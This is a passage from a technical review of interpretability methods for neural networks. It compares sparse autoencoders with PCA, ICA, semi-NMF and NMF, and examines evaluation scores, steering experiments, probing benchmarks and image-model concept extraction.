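The most common score, the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), pairs each learned variable with a different true concept so that the correlations are as high as possible, then averages those correlations. Because MCC counts only these pairs, an undercomplete dictionary can get a perfect score if its few variables each match a concept, even if it misses most of the others. For example, a representation that keeps only one of ten concepts has an MCC of 1.0, but the $R^2$ for predicting all ten concepts from it is about 0.1.

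With more variables than concepts, MCC can instead be too low. If several variables together encode one concept, as the sine and cosine of an angle do, no single variable correlates perfectly with it. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two variables per concept to 0.65 with ten, although no information was missing. DCI-D, another score, measures whether each variable helps to predict only one concept. It should stay low when every variable mixes all the concepts, but it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 variables per concept to 0.80 with ten.

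Chance matches raise MCC too. For $m$ variables of pure noise and $n$ samples, Joshi and colleagues derive an expected score of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

The best cosine among random atoms follows the same pattern, with dimensions in place of samples. They advise against trusting MCC when $m$ is more than about a tenth of $n$. But the ratio isn't the main factor in their formula. At a ratio of one tenth, the noise score is about 0.10 with 100 variables and 1,000 samples, and about 0.01 with 10,000 variables and 100,000 samples.

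The formula assumes that no single sample dominates a correlation. This assumption fails for very sparse codes. Suppose a concept occurs in one of 1,000 samples, and each atom is active on one sample chosen at random. On average, about 16 atoms in a dictionary of 16,384 will match the concept perfectly by chance, compared with fewer than one in a dictionary of 768. If the concept occurs twice and each atom is active twice, the larger dictionary has about a 3% chance of containing a perfect match, so a modest number of positive examples removes most of the problem.

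### Interpretability and steering

One reason to want readable atoms is to control the model with them. *Steering* adds a multiple of an atom to the activations during text generation, to push the output toward the atom's concept. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's automated interpretability score with how well its atoms steered the model. A judge model rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

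The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and had disappeared by an L0 of about 520.

The link between interpretability scores and steering is weak, perhaps because the score depends on the encoder, while steering uses only the decoder's directions. For example, shuffling an SAE's decoder would leave its interpretability score unchanged but cause steering toward the wrong concepts.

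Wang and colleagues then selected the atoms that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the average steering score, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 out of 2. Interpretability had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the percentage gain from selection, which they take as evidence that interpretability is irrelevant for the atoms that steer best. But the percentage gain doesn't measure how well the selected atoms steer. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be near zero even if interpretable atoms still steer better.

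All 90 SAEs had about 16,000 atoms, so the study doesn't show whether larger dictionaries, which have higher interpretability scores, are also better for steering. If their scores are higher mainly because their atoms are narrower, there is little reason to expect better steering.

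## Experiments that test both families

Researchers have published only a handful of direct comparisons between SAEs and the older methods. Most of them give one side more atoms, more data or both:

| Comparison | Atoms, older method | Atoms, SAE | Data, older method | Data, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, PCA | 512 | 1,024 | same as the SAE | 5–50 million activations |
| Cunningham and colleagues, ICA | at most 512 | 1,024 | 4 million activations | 5–50 million activations |
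| Liu and Han, ICA on Gemma 2 2B | at most 2,304 | 16,384 | 1 million activations | 4–16 billion tokens |
| Shafran and colleagues, public SAEs | 100–400 | 16,384 or more | 200 sentences | billions of tokens |
| Shafran and colleagues, matched SAEs | 100 | 100 | 200 sentences | 200 sentences |
| Fel and colleagues, image models | about 20 | 10 | one image class | one image class |

Only the first three rows compare an overcomplete SAE with an older method on the same kind of activation. In the fourth row, the two methods decompose different spaces, and in the last two, the SAE is undercomplete.

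### Descriptions of atoms in a small model

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 atoms from each of five sources in the residual stream of Pythia-70M: an SAE, PCA, ICA, random directions and the stream's own coordinates. GPT-4 described each atom from five short texts that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the atom's activation at every token of ten more texts, half strongly activating and half random. An atom's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

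SAE atoms scored highest on average, and ICA did best among the alternatives. The SAE's lead was large in the early layers, but ICA had roughly caught up by layer 4, and the SAE had hardly any advantage in layer 5, the last layer. The scores were modest in absolute terms. For example, the first five SAE atoms in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

Scoring descriptions by correlation suits sparse atoms. If an atom is zero except on apostrophes, the description "apostrophes" predicts nearly every value, including all the zeros. A PCA component also has small positive and negative values on all the other tokens, which no short description will predict. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the SAE's ability to ignore small values explains its lead and report that it doesn't. When they tested only on random texts, all the scores fell, but the SAE stayed ahead, especially in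 the early layers.

SAEs with half as many atoms as dimensions scored about as well as SAEs with several times more. The gap between the SAE and PCA in this experiment therefore can't come from overcompleteness. It probably comes from sparsity, which SAEs of every size share. The extra atoms mainly improved reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues later found that scores rose with dictionary size, but their SAEs had thousands to tens of thousands of atoms.

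A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, so that "Bob" is the right continuation. They replaced atoms' coefficients, a few at a time, with those from a version of the sentence with a different name, and measured how closely the model's predictions matched those for the other version. Reaching a given match took fewer replacements and smaller changes to the activations with SAE atoms than with PCA components. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage.

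But SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty left more out of their reconstructions, so they couldn't bring the predictions as close to the target, however many atoms the researchers replaced. In Pythia-70M, substituting the SAE's reconstruction for one layer's activations raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40, which is an increase in loss of 0.47 nats.

The results for MLP layers provide even less evidence about overcompleteness. Many atoms died in these layers, and in some dictionaries with twice as many atoms as neurons, fewer than half the atoms were active enough to score. The main MLP comparison used a dictionary with only as many atoms as neurons, though many of these atoms were still easier to interpret than the neurons.

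### Getting ICA to converge

Liu and Han object that the ICA baseline in this study came from an unoptimized, off-the-shelf implementation, which works poorly on language model activations. FastICA is normally considered to have converged only when every component has almost stopped changing between iterations. On 1 million activations per layer from GPT-2, the standard procedure converged in only 2 of 12 layers.

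Scaling every activation to unit length raised the number of accepted layers to 8. Liu and Han also relaxed the condition, accepting a layer if 95% of its components had settled and marking its other components as unstable. This raised the total to 10 and reduced the iterations from 3,107 to 2,741. They refit the remaining layers with fewer components.

| Activations | Strict rule | With the 95% rule as a fallback |
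|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 layers | 6 layers |
| Scaled to unit length | 8 layers | 10 layers |

The scaling improves the algorithm, while the 95% rule mostly changes what counts as success. The rule seems reasonable for exploring a model, since a few slow components needn't invalidate hundreds of stable ones.

The objection to the older baseline is plausible, but Liu and Han didn't repeat the automated description test on Pythia-70M with their improved ICA, so we don't know how much of the gap it would have closed. Their results do show that ICA needs far less data. They fitted each layer on 1 million activations, while each Gemma Scope SAE used 4 to 16 billion training tokens.

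### What people could read in ICA components

Liu and Han had expert annotators examine 50 randomly chosen components from each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each component, the annotators read texts with high scores, proposed a label, and then wrote prompts that should or shouldn't activate it.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
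| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

A GPT-2 component labeled "After" scored −22.4 on that word in a sentence about playing outside after homework. When the annotators changed the word to "when", the score shrank to −1.0. A second expert tested all 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and fully supported 121, with partial support for the other six.

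These are good results for a method with so few components, but the audit leaves out some harder cases. It sampled only converged components and labeled only the side with the strongest example, so a component could pass even if its other side was unreadable. The audit also didn't include SAE atoms, so we can't tell whether 127 out of 150 is better or worse than an SAE would do.

Failures were common among the ten of the 150 components with an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, whose distributions are close to Gaussian or flatter. The annotators found six of these unclear, had low confidence in three and had high confidence in only one. ICA has to find as many directions as its basis can hold, so the least distinctive ones may not represent anything in particular.

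However, high kurtosis isn't a simple sign of a good concept. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs by finding the shortest passage that still puts it among the 15 strongest components at a token. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations of −0.41 to −0.50, and many responded to single words or short phrases. These patterns are easy to recognize from a few examples, which may partly explain why Cunningham and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between kurtosis and their description scores. The scores may favor narrow components, as they may with large dictionaries.

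### Probing with a small basis

Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs on known concepts using the sparse probing test from SAEBench, with eight datasets and two layers of each model. ICA did about as well as the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, another method that avoids most of the compute needed to train an SAE.

They first split each ICA and PCA score into its positive and negative parts, so each component supplies two features. A full basis of 2,304 components for Gemma 2 2B therefore becomes 4,608 features, still far fewer than the SAE's 16,384. The split adds no new axes, but it changes the probing result because SAEBench averages each feature over a text before training the classifier. Suppose a component scores 3 on half of a text's tokens and −3 on the other half. The signed average is zero, as if the component were absent, while each of the split features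 averages 1.5.

Splitting makes the comparison fairer, but ICA is still not sparse. Nearly every component has a nonzero score on every token, so about half of the 4,608 features are active at once, whereas an SAE typically uses a few dozen to a few hundred. ICA's result shows that a few of its features can identify a concept, which is a weaker property than needing only a few features to describe an activation.

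The comparison with PCA is the best controlled part of the experiment, because both methods have at most $d$ components, both went through the same split, and neither has a sparse code. ICA's advantage must therefore come mainly from its choice of directions, which supports using non-Gaussianity rather than variance to find concepts.

ICA might also have an advantage over SAEs simply because it has fewer atoms and so splits concepts less. Liu and Han tested this on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with smaller dictionaries made from only the first atoms of Matryoshka SAEs. These all scored below ICA, so a small dictionary isn't enough by itself to match it. But the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE tend to blend correlated concepts and are trained jointly with the larger ones, so a small SAE trained separately could do better or worse.

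### Removing N atoms from bases of different sizes

Liu and Han also ran targeted probe perturbation, which removes the $N$ features most associated with a class and checks whether only that class's classifier gets worse. ICA outperformed the public SAEs in all three models when $N$ was small or moderate. At large $N$, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes outperformed it.

Part of this pattern follows from the number of features. Five hundred features make up 11% of ICA's 4,608 features for Gemma 2 2B, but only 3% of an SAE's 16,384 atoms. In GPT-2, they make up a third of the full ICA basis, which has 1,536 features after splitting. If the removed features were typical, ICA would lose about 250 nonzero coefficients per token, while an SAE with an L0 of 100 would lose about three. As with PCA, removing hundreds of features from a basis as small as ICA's is likely to damage unrelated concepts.

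The score subtracts the damage to other classes, so size alone can't explain the result. With small $N$, ICA's effect on the intended class grew quickly while its effect on the others stayed fairly small, so the selected components must have been at least somewhat specific to the class. PCA, which has the same number of components, would have been a useful control, but Liu and Han used it only for probing. Chanin's audit found that this measure had almost no correlation with SAE quality when ten atoms were removed. Liu and Han caution against relying on it alone, and the probing result is better evidence for ICA.

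### Whether ICA finds the same directions as an SAE

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity. Among the 50 components per model in the human audit, the values were:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The median cosine is far above chance, because the best match among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.09. But the studies of retrained SAEs counted two atoms as the same only if their cosine was at least 0.7, and few ICA components would meet that standard.

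An ICA component and an SAE atom can behave similarly even when their cosine is only moderate. The GPT-2 component for "After" has a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest SAE atom, and that atom is the most active one in the SAE on the text where the component is strongest. For the three components with the lowest overlap, the nearest atoms weren't active at all on the corresponding texts. Two of those three components also had low-confidence labels, so a poor match doesn't necessarily mean that ICA found a concept the SAE lacks.

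The comparison runs only from ICA components to SAE atoms. A Gemma SAE has so many atoms that even if both sides of every ICA component matched a different atom, over 70% of the atoms would have no partner. ICA's components could therefore all be good and still cover only a small part of what the SAE distinguishes. Splitting and absorption make it hard to tell whether the remaining atoms are additional concepts or finer divisions of the same ones.

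### Groups of neurons against SAEs

Shafran and colleagues tested semi-NMF with 100 to 400 atoms on the neurons of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted it to 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts. They compared it with public SAEs trained on much more text and with 100-atom SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. To get the 100-atom SAEs, they trained 252 with different settings and chose among 2,520 checkpoints.

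To test *concept detection*, a language model described each atom and wrote five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't. For each sentence, Shafran and colleagues took the highest cosine between the atom and any token's activation, then averaged these values over each group of sentences. The score is

$$S = \log\frac{\bar{a}_{\text{activating}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{neutral}}}$$

Over 75% of the semi-NMF atoms had positive scores. Semi-NMF generally matched or beat the public SAEs and did better than the small ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, its average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. With natural logarithms, those scores correspond to ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6.

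The comparison with public SAEs is between spaces of different sizes, a problem that more data wouldn't fix. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, semi-NMF decomposes the neurons' activations, which have 14,336 dimensions, while the public SAEs decompose the MLP's output, which has 4,096. Unrelated directions tend to have smaller cosines in the larger space. If the activations pointed in random directions, the typical cosine would be about 0.008 for the neurons and 0.016 for the output. Two atoms that matched their concepts equally well would then differ in score by about 0.6 because of the difference in dimensions alone. Real activations don't point in random directions, so the actual bias could be smaller or larger.

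The ratio can also be higher for the less clearly separated atom. Average cosines of 0.20 and 0.01 give a score of 3.0, while 0.60 and 0.10 give 1.8 even though they are further apart. The test uses cosines for every method, so it leaves out the threshold that an SAE's encoder would normally apply.

The small SAEs avoid the first problem because they decompose the same neurons as semi-NMF. But 200 sentences probably contain only a few thousand tokens, and Shafran and colleagues report that training was unstable and produced either dense codes or many dead atoms. Their result is good evidence that semi-NMF works better with very little data, though it provides little evidence about SAEs as people normally use them.

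### Steering and other causal tests

Shafran and colleagues also added atoms to the activations while the model continued the phrase "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions, and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text expressed the atom's concept and how fluent it was. Each atom received the combined score from its best setting, on a scale from 0 to 2. Multiplying a semi-NMF atom by the MLP's output weights turns it into a direction in the output space, so the difference between the two spaces matters less here than in the detection test.

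Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. Although it is unsupervised, it often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept. Its scores were still low. On Llama 3.1 8B, semi-NMF averaged 0.10 in the first layer and peaked at 0.45 in layer 23.

The choice of atoms probably helped semi-NMF. Its atoms came from sentences written to illustrate clear concepts, while Shafran and colleagues drew 100 atoms at random from each public SAE. Wang and colleagues roughly doubled their SAEs' average steering score by selecting atoms that strongly affected the model's predictions. Selecting SAE atoms in a similar way might have narrowed the gap with semi-NMF.

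An experiment in GPT-2 Large also supports the idea that semi-NMF finds groups of neurons the model uses. Amplifying the neurons shared by all seven weekday atoms raised the logits of every weekday by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting in SAEs may therefore reflect how the model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than only a side effect of training. The evidence for weekdays is convincing, but training for sparsity can also favor splitting where the model has no such structure.

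The steering comparison omitted PCA and ICA because earlier work had found that both do worse than SAEs in causal tests. The evidence that PCA does worse is stronger than the evidence that ICA does. Of these two methods, the name-replacement experiment of Cunningham and colleagues included only PCA. So did AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, in which PCA steered worse than SAEs. But AxBench uses PCA differently than other work does, taking the first component of activations from texts about a single concept instead of fitting one basis to general text.

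SAEs didn't do well in AxBench either, where simple supervised methods such as difference-in-means outperformed them. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also from 2025, SAE atoms were no better than the raw coordinates of the activations at locating a variable the model uses. PCA's weakness at steering is therefore only a weak reason to steer with an SAE instead, though it is a reason to avoid steering with PCA.

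### Image models

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, fitting each method separately to ten ImageNet classes. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Relative error | Share of zeros in codes | Instability | Distance from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
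| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Lower is better for every measure except the share of zeros, where a higher value means a sparser code. K-means uses one concept at a time, so its 95% share of zeros implies 20 concepts per class. NMF used about 11 of the 20 for an average image and had only slightly more error than PCA. Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise. The other two classifiers gave the same ranking on error and stability.

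The stability column shows how much the atoms changed when the methods were fitted to different subsets of the images. PCA did much worse than the others, plausibly because its axes can rotate freely when several directions have similar variances. But the measure uses cosines, and these activations have no negative entries, so K-means and NMF atoms are nonnegative too. Even unrelated nonnegative vectors can have high cosines (about 0.5 if their entries follow independent exponential distributions), while unrelated PCA axes have cosines near zero. Some of PCA's apparent instability may come from this difference, so the scores need a separate chance baseline for each method.

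The study has no such numbers for SAEs. An SAE appears only in a visual comparison of concepts for the "rabbit" class, where NMF's concepts looked particularly easy to interpret. That SAE had three encoder layers and just 10 atoms for 2,048 dimensions, so the comparison provides no evidence about large, overcomplete dictionaries.

Larger SAEs for image models are unstable. Fel, Lubana and colleagues found in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) that SAEs trained on similar data could learn very different dictionaries. They made the atoms more consistent by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. Ding and colleagues had used a similar constraint to bring matrix factorization atoms closer to cluster centers.

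### One class or the whole dataset

Fitting a method to one class at a time gives it information that an SAE trained on a whole dataset doesn't have. In the combined ImageNet dictionary of 20,000 atoms described earlier, each image can use only the 20 atoms for its class. Identifying those 20 takes about 10 bits, enough to name one of the 1,000 classes. For an SAE with 20,000 atoms and 20 active per image, identifying the active atoms takes about 225 bits if all combinations are equally likely.

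Fitting concepts to a single class also makes atoms look more specific. Every example of a concept fitted only to rabbit images shows a rabbit. In a dictionary fitted to the whole dataset, an atom for rabbit ears also has to stay inactive on hares, donkeys and hundreds of other classes. Testing both atoms only on rabbit images would hide this difference.

With separate dictionaries, the same concept can also be counted many times. If grass appears in the background of 100 animal classes, each class may have its own grass atom, whereas a shared dictionary could use one atom for all of them. However, concepts that are constant within a class become easier to find in the full dataset. For example, PCA can miss the dog's head when all the pictures show dogs, but the head contributes variance once the data also include cars and furniture.

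A fair test would fit both methods either to the same mixture of classes or to each class separately. Semi-NMF's results on language models have a milder version of this problem, because its 200 sentences covered about 20 chosen concepts, while the public SAEs had to represent general text.
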